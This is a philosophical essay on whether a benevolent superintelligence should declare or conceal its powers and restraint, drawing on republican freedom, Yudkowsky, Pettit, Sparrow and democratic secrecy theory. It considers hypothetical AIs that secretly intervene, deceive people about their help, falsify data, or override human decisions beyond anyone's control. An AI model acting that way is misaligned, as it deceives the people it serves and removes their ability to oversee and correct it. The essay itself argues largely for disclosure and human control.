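The argument from civic friendship is that citizens share a good when they keep just institutions going together, as the members of an orchestra do when they play well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players would miss this good if they couldn't hear one another's contributions. If somebody also secretly corrected their wrong notes before the sound reached the audience, the concert would go beautifully, but the players would congratulate each other on a performance they hadn't given. The third argument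 is that people are more likely to support institutions they can see to be just, so public rules last longer. This gives the machine a practical reason for openness but not a principled one, and the reason would lapse if a secret arrangement proved more stable.

Joseph Raz and Steven Wall deny that political autonomy in this demanding sense matters much. If they are right, a people that unknowingly lives under a good protector has lost less than Rawls's followers think. Even then, members of the parliament have a reason to want the information, because they are trying to pass a good law on dams and lack a relevant fact.

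### A world without meddling gods

A superintelligence needs to do more than announce that it exists and means well. Adrian Piper imagined a community of enlightened utilitarians who each decide whether to keep a promise by calculating the results. Because they all know this about one another, they can't be sure what the others will do, and they find it hard to coordinate. Piper concluded that even such people might have a reason for secrecy. A superintelligence that openly judged every case on its merits would create the same uncertainty on a larger scale, and people would be unable to plan even though they knew about it.

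Fixed rules are the other solution, and Yudkowsky's proposal in *Free to Optimize* centres on them. He starts from *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts must follow earlier decisions. The usual rationale is that people can sign contracts and choose how to behave only if they can predict what the courts will do, so judges shouldn't always try to reach the best result in the case before them. On this view, the law's purpose is to give people a predictable environment in which they can improve their own futures.

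Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence might help people in a similar way. People will pray to anything that resembles a god, as they do even when no god is there. But nobody prays to gravity to ignore an aeroplane, because people understand that gravity works the same way for everyone. They learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. The least poisonous help he can think of is a world that has better rules, stable and understandable enough for people to use, and is otherwise "free of meddling gods". He proposes this as a minimum that any rival plan should match.

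He doesn't say what the improved rules would be, but in the example of the town and its dam, the machine could make unsound rock always turn red a year before it gives way. It would do this for every town, whether or not the town deserved it. People would still have to walk up the valley and look, and a town that didn't would lose its dam. This kind of help also doesn't aim at a particular result for a particular person. Yudkowsky thinks help aimed that way can take control of her life away from her, even if it is worth only $250.

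A commenter on the post adds that binding rules make judges fairer. A judge who knows her decision will bind later courts has to think about whether it makes a good rule, and can't just favour the party she likes. If a good man drives carelessly and hits a loathsome man who was driving well, the good man has to pay. A benevolent machine would constantly face pressure to make exceptions, since there would always be some careful, likeable town that the rules had failed. If it made an exception for one town, every other town would have a reason to ask for one.

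Another commenter doubts that rules good enough to be worth having could be simple enough to understand. Gravity is simple, but a rule such as "nobody dies of an honest mistake" depends on what counts as honest and what counts as a mistake. Applying it takes intelligence, so people would be living under the judgement of an alien mind and calling it a law of nature. The commenter thinks it might be better for such a mind to seem like a person, because people are good at predicting each other. A reply in the same discussion says that a judge's thinking is far more complicated than the laws of electromagnetism, but other people find it easy to predict because their own minds work in much the same way. They would not have this advantage with a superintelligence.

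This objection limits what the machine can offer. It could turn bad rock red, but it couldn't abolish injustice by a rule that people could plan around. Yudkowsky says that modern legal systems fail his standard because no one can know all the regulations, and a comment below the post proposes that the whole law be short enough to read in a month of eight-hour nights. If the machine published ten million pages of limits, people couldn't know them all either.

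### The helper who lies about helping

A superintelligence that promised not to help people but then helped them anyway might keep them alert while still protecting them from disaster. Yudkowsky's first response is that this approach "didn't work too well" for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve. Investors who have seen one rescue expect another, whatever the bank says. Yudkowsky concedes that a superintelligence might lie more convincingly.

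His main objection, that people may want to really steer their lives, rests on the more general point that people can want things to be true, not only to feel true. Someone who wants a love affair wants it with another conscious being, not with a puppet she mistakes for one. If people are firm that they don't want to be fooled in this way, a machine that serves them should respect that wish like any other. He also considers altering people so that they would try just as hard even when they expected help, but he would rather change their surroundings first.

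This argument is strong against the lying helper and the protector god, which both rescue people and let them think they rescued themselves. It is weaker against a superintelligence that hides and does nothing, because people who believe the outcome depends on them are then right. The case for this superintelligence also revealing itself has to rest on the parliament's need to know what powers it is legislating under.

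The argument also depends on what people happen to want. Some might prefer the comfortable illusion, just as some would stay with the puppet. Yudkowsky's condition, that people can state the preference firmly, allows for them, but it's hard to see how a machine could deceive half a town about the dam while being honest with the other half.

### Silent as the laws of nature

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), written a few weeks before that post, Yudkowsky sketched what he thought a good superintelligence should do. It would set up a world that worked by better rules and then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". It would vanish when people no longer needed it. One reason he gives for liking this picture is that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

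Yudkowsky doesn't say whether he means the silence as openness or concealment. The laws of nature are silent in the sense that they come without explanation and prayer doesn't change them, but they apply to everyone alike, and anyone can discover them by experiment. If the machine's rules are like this, they aren't secret.

An agent would have chosen these rules, though, whereas nobody chose the law of gravity, as far as physicists can tell. If people worked out every rule but never learned that an agent had chosen them, they would have all the predictability that Yudkowsky asks for and still be badly wrong about their situation. If the machine instead explained at the start what it was about to do, and people taught this to their children, everybody would still know after it fell silent that an agent had chosen the rules, just as people know that somebody wrote a law that is still in force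 after the legislator has retired.

The second reading fits better with his refusal to be fooled. It also makes the machine's disappearance safer. People who had relied on it to prevent a nuclear war would urgently need to know that it was gone, so even an otherwise silent superintelligence would have to tell them before it left.

Yudkowsky adds that he is "barred" from building this picture into a machine, because he thinks programmers should not impose their own values and a friendly AI should take its aims from what people would agree on after enough reflection. Whether it declared its limits would then depend on what people turned out to want. The economist Robin Hanson, whom he was answering, replied that this was still one man's choice of what the machine should love, and that many people would see the project as an act of war against them. Even if the rules were an improvement, they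 would still be imposed, but if the builders declared them in advance, the people who objected would at least hear about them while they could still do something.

### Holding back because one might be wrong

So far the machine has held back to protect people's independence. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives it a different reason to hold back, that it may be mistaken. He wants designers to make superintelligent AI humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning it doesn't act alone.

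Schwitzgebel's model of humility is a professor who teaches Kant to undergraduates. The professor knows far more than the students and could win any argument with them, but can still accept that a student may be right about a particular passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view. Caution means trying a small step, waiting to see how people react, and thinking again before taking the next. Schwitzgebel contrasts this with the rule that anyone who calculates that outcome A is better than outcome B should bring A about. Under that rule, if any one agent can bring A about, A will happen even when 99 per cent of those involved think B is better.

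Schwitzgebel rules out manipulation. A multilateral machine may give people information and arguments, but it has to present both sides fairly and seek people's support before it acts. He doesn't discuss whether it should tell people how powerful it is, but his requirements go a long way towards making it do so, because it can't ask a town to let it strengthen the rock without revealing that it can.

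Humility also gives a superintelligence a reason for openness that the other motives don't. A machine that is sure of its judgement declares its limits for people's benefit, but one that suspects it may be wrong also does so for its own, since people might spot the mistake. If it hides its restraint, it can watch people closely but never hears what they would say about its policy.

Part of the essay could instead support covert restraint. Schwitzgebel cites the ancient Daoists, who in his reading valued the patterns of the world for their own sake and thought it better not to intrude. A Daoist superintelligence might view people as a nature lover views wild animals, and let events take their sometimes painful course. It might also stay hidden, as nature lovers usually do. Jared Harris, commenting on the essay, worried that this attitude could lead to "invisible manipulation" of the less powerful,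 and quoted a saying about the best leader, whose people claim when the work is done that they did it themselves. Schwitzgebel replied that he was inclined to agree. An anonymous commenter went further and called the Daoist path dangerous, because it would permit a machine to manage human beings as keepers manage wildlife.

Caution is also hard to combine with the fixed rules that Yudkowsky wants. A machine that pauses and reassesses after every step will sometimes decide that a rule was a mistake. It could change rules reluctantly, as courts overturn precedent, and give long public notice first, but people would then have to plan for possible changes.

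### Refusing to tie the shoelaces

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more everyday example of open restraint in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He argues that machines should have no purpose except to satisfy human preferences. People don't want to become feeble and dependent in the long run, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help. It would tell someone to tie his own shoelaces, as parents do when they decide that a child is old enough.

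Russell worries about the alternative, a world like that of E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everybody and people do little except give and listen to lectures. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because civilisation would have collapsed otherwise. He fears that people could quickly lose the habit of learning if machines remove that need.

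A parent can refuse to tie a child's shoelace without pretending to have forgotten how, and the child still learns to tie it. Pupils also learn when a teacher openly holds back an answer. These examples challenge the claim that people will stay capable only if they think nobody can help them, although they are weak evidence about how a civilisation would respond. The child also expects the parent to step in if a car is coming, and people might likewise expect a superintelligence to step in when they are in serious danger.

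Open refusal has another advantage on Russell's own principles. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it from their behavior. When a machine refuses openly, people can protest that this particular shoelace doesn't matter to them and that they would rather spend the time on something else, which teaches the machine something about their preferences. Nobody protests if it secretly does less than it could, and it may take their silence for consent.

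The comparison with parenting is less reassuring about who decides, because parents judge when a child is ready and the child has no say. A superintelligence that kindly announced each refusal could still be treating adults as children. This is one reason to want it to state its limits in advance and in general terms.

### Writing the declaration

The simplest declaration is a promise never to intervene. It is easy to understand and plan around, but a benevolent machine may find it impossible to keep. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, the machine would have to either break its promise or let them die. If it already knows that it would intervene, it is lying when it makes the promise.

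Kant's "Perpetual Peace" begins with a similar case. Under its first article, a peace treaty is invalid if the parties have silently kept back grounds for a future war, because they have signed only a truce. Later, Kant considers a state that promises to aid another but privately reserves the right to break the promise if its own survival is threatened. If it announced that reservation, nobody would want it as an ally. A superintelligence that declares "I will never intervene" while thinking "unless it is really serious" is making the same reservation, and is therefore lying about whether it will help.

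A superintelligence does better to state the exceptions to its restraint. It might promise to prevent anything that would end human civilisation, to warn of lesser dangers when asked, and to leave everything else alone. It could also promise to report each intervention afterwards, so that people would know which of their successes were their own. The townspeople would then know that nobody was going to strengthen their rock, and that they could find out about it by asking.

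Exceptions have a drawback, because people will plan around them too. If the machine promised to prevent any accident that would kill more than a thousand people, a city of fifty thousand below a dam might cut its inspections, while a village of nine hundred would have to keep paying for its own. Builders might even prefer the larger and more dangerous dam because it came with a guarantee. A vaguer promise would be harder to exploit, but also harder for honest planners to rely on. The best exceptions are probably for events that nobody could profit from triggering, such as the end of civilisation, and for offers of information that people have to request and act on themselves.

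The town would learn a great deal about the power above it from such a declaration. It could quote the declaration in debates, teach it in schools and complain when the machine seemed to depart from it. But the machine would still have written the terms, and the town could not enforce them on its own.

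## The objection that unchecked power removes freedom either way

Republican political theorists, who take their name from ancient Rome and not from the American party, hold that a person lacks freedom if another agent can interfere in her life at will, even if it never does. A superintelligence that writes its own limits can also rewrite them, so on their view the people under it are unfree whether it hides its rules or publishes them.

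### Freedom under a kind master

Roman law contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Republicans still reason from this relationship, and the kind master interests them most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom just means that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and one who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side becomes freer over time. Republicans think this view of freedom gets slavery wrong. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

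They make the same point about peoples. An empire might hardly govern one of its colonies. If the colonists rebel and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire did, they will face more interference, but most people would say they have gained freedom. In 1769 Joseph Priestley said that the lightly governed American colonies were in servitude, because the power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

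The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to turn this intuition into a theory. He calls the slave's condition domination, and in 1997 he gave three conditions for it. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so arbitrarily;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that interference includes removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. A superintelligence that planted false survey data about the rock under a town's dam would therefore be interfering in the town's choice. The choices that matter most to Pettit are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs.

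A decision is "arbitrary" here if nothing outside the agent's will forces the agent to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people understand them. Such a decision need not be cruel or capricious, and it can even be wise and generous.

Every state interferes with its citizens, so Pettit has to explain how anyone could be free under a government. He answers that interference doesn't dominate people who control it. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him never to return it with less than 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses to hand it over, he frustrates her, but on her instructions. Citizens can't each instruct the state this way, because they disagree about what it should do. But they can share control of it through elections and contest its decisions in court, in the press and on the streets.

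Pettit holds that a good system of control passes what he calls the tough-luck test. If a woman learns that the state will build a prison behind her house, she should have good reason to think she was just unlucky, because a fair procedure would have produced that decision even if no official had wished her ill.

### The pets of a friendly machine

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) examines what would be wrong with that outcome in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Many researchers worry about how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that people would lose their freedom even if those researchers succeeded, because they would still be under the superintelligence's power, as pets are under the power of a kind owner.

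Sparrow argues that a friendly machine that interfered only in people's interests would still threaten their freedom, since a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the machine could consult people first and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. But he says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", which he takes to require two things. A government must listen to its citizens and justify itself to them, and they must be able to stop it when they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could listen patiently, but people who write about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, nobody could stop it.

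Suppose a superintelligence's builders could guarantee that it would never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he argues that people would still be at its mercy, because it could "eat" them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, it would have to be unable to act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of ever wanting to. He doubts that anybody could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something with such limits would count as an agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, since its idea of people's interests might be slightly wrong.

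It is hard to see why the difference between never wanting to do harm and being unable to want to should matter so much. If the test is what the machines could do if they wanted to, both are equally powerful and both dominate. If the test is whether they might actually do harm, a machine with a reliable guarantee is nearly as safe as one that is incapable of wanting to. Republicans seem committed to the first test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they want to make the master less of a master rather than a better person. Designing a machine's motives, however well, only makes a better master, so Sparrow probably concedes too much when he suggests that the right design could preserve freedom.

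He concludes that anyone who expects AI research to produce a superintelligence should reconsider the research. He allows that people might sometimes have reason to agree to become a machine's pets, so long as they recognise that they would be giving up their freedom.

### Whether it would be so bad

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that if Sparrow is right, we should also hope there is no God. Luck defines God minimally, as an agent at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine. God could interfere in anybody's choices, and people couldn't remove him from power even if he consulted them first. So anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, must reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

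The comparison also helps Luck with the question about agency. A perfectly good God can't have immoral desires, and few people think this stops him from being an agent. Most humans can't want to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too.

A republican could accept the conclusion about God. She could also point out that somebody would have to decide whether to build the machine, which is not true of God. But the comparison shows that many people would welcome at least one master, and it leads to Luck's main proposal. He thinks we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while a good agent can still overrule us for the right reasons, rather than maximal freedom, which would leave nobody able to overrule us.

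He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives people technologies that make them rich, decadent and frightened of the rest of the galaxy, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that has or may soon have a superintelligence of its own. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops the attack.

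The second future is plainly better, at least for the aliens. But republicans don't object to stopping people from attacking others. A law against murder frustrates murderers without dominating them, as long as they share control of the law with everybody else. The example shows that somebody should stop the attack, but not that a machine beyond anyone's control should do it. In a third future, people who are still sober could order the machine to refuse any later command to attack, much as Andrea gives her key to Bob. Luck could reply that if their descendants can repeal the order, they will, and if they can't, nobody alive controls the machine. Republicans face the same difficulty with any constitutional clause that nobody can amend, though the stakes are higher here.

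Luck's story also assumes that the machine has good judgement, but people living through the second future would see only that it had cancelled their decision. In a less extreme dispute, they might well be right, and they would have no way to make the machine reconsider.

His other example is parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some arbitrary power over their children, because removing all of it would also destroy the care and intimacy that children need, but that they should raise children in the least dominating way they can. Laws on children's rights have reduced this power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that as a gain, because a good relationship can still contain something it would be better to have less of. People would never catch up with a superintelligence as children do with their parents, and no court could take them away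 from it as one can take a child away from a cruel parent.

Luck uses the example of parents and children only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, and it does show that. He doesn't claim that adults are like children, and he says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly machine would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. He and Sparrow largely agree that such a machine would dominate people, and disagree mainly about how much that matters.

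### A very small chance of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two theorists of liberty, deny that the kind master's power reduces freedom just by existing. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* sets out their view that how free someone is now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. Huseynli (2022) describes this as counting every possible interference, weighted by its probability.

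Suppose, with invented figures, that a superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance each year of cancelling a town's decisions, while the elected provincial government has a one-in-ten chance. If the interferences are otherwise alike, Carter and Kramer must say that the government reduces the town's freedom far more. A republican would say that the superintelligence reduces it more, because the town has some control over the government and none over the superintelligence.

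Pettit's best-known objection to theories like Carter and Kramer's concerns flattery. John Danaher explains the argument in *Freedom*, a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). If freedom is the absence of interference, a person can become free by ingratiating herself with whoever might interfere. Pettit finds this absurd, because fawning on a powerful man is a way of coping with unfreedom, not escaping it. Carter and Kramer can answer that freedom also depends on which actions a person can perform together. A slave who may travel only if he flatters his master can't both travel and refuse to flatter him, so he has lost an option even if his master never beats him.

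This answer works well for masters who want flattery, but a benevolent superintelligence presumably wouldn't want it. If people could insult it and still do as they liked, Carter and Kramer would say they had lost very little freedom. As Goldwater reports, they concede that on their account the slave's unfreedom depends on likelihood and contingent fact. Pettit doesn't accept this. In his 2026 paper, he distinguishes the worry that a powerful agent may well interfere from the worry that people are under its power. The second worry remains however unlikely interference becomes.

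Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the two theories pick out different things or describe the same thing differently. Human history is little help, because people with unlimited power have so often used it. A benevolent superintelligence would separate the power to interfere from the probability of interference more completely than any human master could, and in this case the theories give different answers. Republicans seem right that the town's position would be precarious even if interference were unlikely. But if the guarantee of restraint were perfect, it would be much harder to say what the town had lost apart from its standing.

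The protector god of *Life 3.0* also removes a good deal of freedom by Carter and Kramer's measure, because it nudges people all the time. By the same measure, a hidden machine that was almost certain never to act would remove almost none, and telling people about it would make no difference unless this changed the odds of its acting.

### Power or rank

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who sympathises with much of republicanism, thinks it misdescribes what people dislike about having a master. In *Replies*, he calls concerns with domination "an unstable amalgam" of different worries. He has argued that the better complaint is about inferiority, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy.

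One of his objections is that domination would be everywhere. If a person is unfree whenever others could interfere with her, then she is never free, because her neighbours could always band together against her. Pettit answers that an agent that has the power to interfere is different from one that might come into existence someday. Neighbours who have never organised are a possible future threat, and she should worry about them only in proportion to how likely that threat is. Similarly, a town in a world without a superintelligence faces the risk that somebody will build one, but nothing dominates it yet.

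Kolodny's own theory has odd results for a superintelligence. According to Pettit's summary, inferiority holds only between individual human beings, and only when one of them registers it. The stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker person fears it or is grateful that the stronger doesn't use it. A machine couldn't be anyone's superior in this sense, though the people who built and instructed it might be. People also wouldn't feel inferior to a machine they had never heard of. If the complaint is about rank, hiding the machine removes it, and announcing the machine might create something very like it, because people would start to feel afraid or grateful.

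Pettit thinks that an ideal of this kind is not demanding enough. His example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If her problem were only inferiority, it would be enough for Torvald to have goodwill and perhaps to regret his power. A republican thinks Nora needs a different law. A hidden protector is like Torvald, except that the people under its power don't know about it.

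### The master nobody can see

Pettit accepts that people can live under domination without knowing it. Someone who finds out years later that another person had power over her basic liberties will realise that she wasn't fully free at the time. Only the powerful agent has to know about the power, because an agent that doesn't know it can interfere can't do so at will. A hidden superintelligence knows it can interfere, so it dominates people as much as a visible one.

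Covert restraint also takes away the usual remedies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a government has to use its discretion, republicans want officials to give public reasons for their decisions, and they want everyone to have an equal opportunity to object and a place to take objections. People can't object to a decision they don't know about. Unlike the slave in the kind master's house, people with a hidden master also don't know whom to resent, and resentment is one of the things that lead people to demand a charter or a vote.

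Pettit's "eyeball test" shows how thorough the concealment would be. In a free society, he says, people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test if everyone knows about the superintelligence, because they would pander to it as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. People who had never heard of the machine would do none of this, so anyone who judged by their behaviour would conclude that they were free.

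Sparrow treats the test as a guide to whether people feel dominated, and so to whether they are, on the assumption that they usually understand their relationships with others. A hidden superintelligence makes that assumption false. In Pettit's more careful wording, people fail the test if they have any good reason for fear or deference because of another's power to interfere. Someone can have such a reason without knowing it, just as a man asleep in a burning house has good reason to leave. People under a hidden superintelligence therefore fail Pettit's version of the test and are wrong to feel confident.

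The same is true of the tough-luck test. A hidden machine can make the disappointments it arranges look like bad luck. If a farmer's irrigation scheme failed because the machine preferred another scheme, she would blame the weather, when she needed a fair procedure and a chance to complain.

Pettit says that good laws protect citizens from one another just by being there, as antibodies protect someone who has never heard of them. A defender of covert restraint might argue that a secret guardian could do this too. If it reliably stopped employers from bullying workers and husbands from ruling wives, people might dominate each other less than they do now, without ever learning why. But unlike antibodies, the guardian has a will of its own and could change its mind, so people would be less subject to each other only by being subject to a much more powerful master.

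### What a declaration changes

If the machine declares that it will never alter a vote, it can still alter one, just as Priestley's England could still have taken the last penny after promising to take only the first. A declaration alone therefore reveals domination without ending it. It may also make people's lives worse for a while, because they will now be fearful and deferential, as Sparrow predicts.

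Republicans disagree about what is enough to make power non-arbitrary, and this affects how far a declaration can help. On one view, associated with the political theorist Frank Lovett, effective rules that everybody knows must reliably control the power, even when circumstances change. A declaration can supply the common knowledge, but not the reliable control. On the other view, which Pettit holds, the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. Limits that the machine chose for itself don't meet this condition, however good they are. *The Solved World*, an essay on life under a benevolent superintelligence, calls areas of life that such a machine sets aside for human decision "enclosures", because the machine still chose their boundaries.

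Fixed general rules have some value. Pettit distinguishes a state's power to pick on particular people from its power to choose which laws everybody lives under. A superintelligence that couldn't depart from Yudkowsky's stable, impartial rules would lose the first power, so it could no longer favour one town over another. It would keep the second if it had chosen the rules. If it follows the rules only because it thinks it should, it still has both powers. Pettit draws a similar distinction between officials who behave well because a constitution binds them and those who do so out of conscience.

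Conscience is rarely the only thing that restrains powerful people. Pettit notes that social norms and the fear of losing other people's esteem can restrain the rich where the law doesn't. These pressures work because even rich people need others. A superintelligence might value people's good opinion, but it wouldn't need it and could presumably stop caring about it.

To dominate people less, then, the machine would have to give up some of its power or knowledge. It could help them build a second superintelligence able to block it, or give them a switch it couldn't disable. By Pettit's reasoning, it could even free them by erasing its knowledge of its own strength, though a superintelligence would probably soon work it out again. Some of these measures might be impossible, and a second superintelligence could be another master unless people controlled it. But no arrangement could give people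 control unless they knew the machine existed.

People therefore cannot end the machine's domination without a declaration, but the declaration does little to reduce that domination until they can enforce it. This gives a republican a reason to prefer the open machine to the hidden one, even though neither leaves people free. Timing also matters because, if Sparrow is right about the machine's power, people who hear the declaration only after the machine is built have already lost their freedom and can get it back only if the machine agrees.

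## The case for secret powers that are openly acknowledged

Democracies already let their spies and police keep secrets under public rules. A superintelligence could similarly tell people that it will sometimes intervene, publish the rules it will follow, and warn them that it won't say when it has acted. People would then know that the machine exists, which republican theorists think they must know to control it, but they would not know, for example, which dams it had strengthened.

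### Secret details and public policies

Dennis Thompson described the underlying problem in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials do, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. An official can't ask the public to approve a secret operation, because asking would give the secret away. Pozen reports that Thompson compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

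Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already proposed a solution in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). A government may keep the details of a policy secret if the policy itself is public and citizens know it is doing so. Citizens must also be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards. Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, applies this to secret prisons. The government would need citizens' approval to have such prisons at all, but it wouldn't have to discuss any particular one. The example also shows that a policy can meet Gutmann and Thompson's criterion and still be bad.

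Their criterion is a form of second-order publicity. Under first-order publicity, people would know the details too. Luban reached a similar position in "The Publicity Principle" (1996) from Kant's publicity test, which a secret policy can pass if its maxim is general enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban also thinks the best way to get officials to write policies fit for publication is to make publication more likely. That is a reason to publish the general rules rather than just imagine doing so.

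A benevolent superintelligence would need fewer secrets than a government. Pozen lists four common arguments for state secrecy: it keeps information from dangerous people, lets officials discuss things frankly, protects privacy, and saves money. A superintelligence doesn't need privacy to think frankly, and it can afford to answer questions. The other two arguments still apply. If it stopped someone from making a plague and then explained how it had caught him, the next person would know what to avoid. If it persuaded a farmer not to kill himself, his neighbours would have no right to hear about it. The dam example suggests another reason for secrecy, which is that people may take more care if they can't tell where the superintelligence has helped. Only evidence about how people behave can show whether they would.

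### Unmarked cars and misled volunteers

Drivers know that the police use unmarked cars, and a legislature can ban the practice if voters dislike it. Restaurant owners know that an inspector may turn up without warning and what she will look at. In both cases people can accept or reject the policy without knowing when or where an official will use it.

But unmarked police cars and surprise kitchen inspections are secret only until the police stop a driver or the inspector introduces herself. A superintelligence that secretly strengthens the rock under a dam starts keeping its secret when it acts, and might keep it for centuries. It also hides more than the time and place of its action, because people who don't know about the repair will misunderstand why their dam is standing.

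Some medical and psychological experiments are a closer match. Researchers who study the placebo effect, for example, may get useless results if the volunteers know what the study is about. In 2004 the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed authorised deception. Before anyone agrees to take part, the researchers say that they have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study because it wouldn't work otherwise. They add that an independent ethics panel has confirmed that the consent form describes the main risks accurately, and that they will explain everything at the end. Volunteers don't know which statement is false, so they can't consent to that particular deception, but they can agree to be deceived within the stated limits or decline to take part.

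A people could give a superintelligence similar permission, though they would be wise to allow silence more readily than lies. If it could fake geological surveys, engineers would have to doubt every survey, including the honest ones. Only declining to say where it had acted would leave people's other sources of information intact.

The comparison has limits. A volunteer gives up knowing the truth about one study, usually for a short time, and other humans know what the researchers are hiding. People under a superintelligence would give up knowing the truth about many subjects, for much longer, and they couldn't leave.

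### What the machine would have to publish

If a superintelligence announces, "I will sometimes intervene, under these rules, and will not tell you when," people have something to consent to only if the rules are informative. The rules would have to cover what it can do, what its goals are, what it will never do, who can withdraw its permission, and when it will reveal what it has done.

The machine has to describe its powers in enough detail for people to have some idea of what it might be doing. Pozen explains why with an example from Gutmann and Thompson. During the Second World War, the American government carried out radiation experiments on human subjects. The public knew about the war and expected the government to keep military plans secret, but the technology was so new, and the decision to test it on people so shocking, that this general knowledge gave them no real warning. Similarly,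 people who know only that a machine "manages serious risks" have no reason to suspect that it can alter bedrock or put ideas into their dreams. The machine also has to tell people about any new kind of power it later acquires.

A superintelligence that openly acknowledges its secret powers has to state its purposes and its limits separately, because a purpose alone limits very little. American police withhold their investigative methods from defendants on the reasonable ground that criminals who knew the methods could evade them. The article *Law Enforcement Privilege* objects that courts use this same argument to test each claim of secrecy, which makes the power almost boundless, since nearly any fact about police work might help some criminal. A superintelligence that kept secrets "whenever secrecy makes people more careful" would have the same kind of power. It needs limits that hold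 even when breaking them would serve its purpose. It might promise never to alter a vote, tamper with anybody's mind or kill, which would rule out the fatal stroke that Tegmark's protector god might have given Hitler.

Governments usually want an exception for emergencies. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues against building one into the rules. If a principle gives way once a danger is great enough, each unforeseen danger will give officials a reason to lower the threshold, and they can keep lowering it until the principle has no force. British ministers, for example, could veto the release of Cabinet minutes in "exceptional circumstances", and the Information Commissioner complained that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional. A superintelligence would foresee far more dangers than any minister, so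 an open-ended exception could soon override all its other promises.

People also need to know how the machine interprets its promises. George W. Bush's administration secretly decided that the federal law against torture didn't restrain the president in wartime. Anyone could read the law, but they couldn't learn from it what the government thought it was allowed to do. Pozen therefore wants governments to disclose their legal interpretations as well as their policies. A machine that had promised never to alter a vote might conclude that rewriting the news every voter reads doesn't count as altering one. If it published that interpretation before acting on it, people would have a chance to object.

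People will also ask about particular dams. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to reject this practice if the public can discuss the permitted grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. The superintelligence could refuse in the same way, as long as it gave the same answer about dams it had never touched. It would still have to warn people about dangers it didn't intend to prevent, because residents who took "no comment" as reassurance might drown.

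The rules should also name a body, such as a parliament or the voters in a referendum, that can withdraw the permission without having to learn any particular secret. They should also specify what would happen after withdrawal, because people could consider it calmly if it ended only the secret interventions, but hardly anyone would dare vote for it if they would also lose their medicines and flood warnings. A superintelligence could ignore the vote, so republicans would say that it still dominated people. But people could at least see that it had broken a public rule.

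### Opening the records

The hardest rule to write is the one about disclosing past interventions. Jeremy Bentham believed that publishing a secret would eventually stop doing harm, while the benefits of publicity would never end. Pozen considers delayed disclosure second best because outsiders can no longer influence the decision, though it may be the best option in practice. In his account, a people can first decide what kinds of secrets to allow, go without the details for a while, and judge the results later.

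Suppose the machine opens its records after thirty years, and the town learns that its dam stands on bad rock and that its engineers were wrong. By then, other towns may have copied the design and built ten more dams on the same kind of rock. The machine could prevent this by announcing immediately that this kind of rock is dangerous. It could still wait thirty years to reveal that it had strengthened some of this rock, and where. Some townspeople would check their own valley and guess what the machine had done, but that seems acceptable if it keeps the rest of the country from concluding that such rock is safe to build on.

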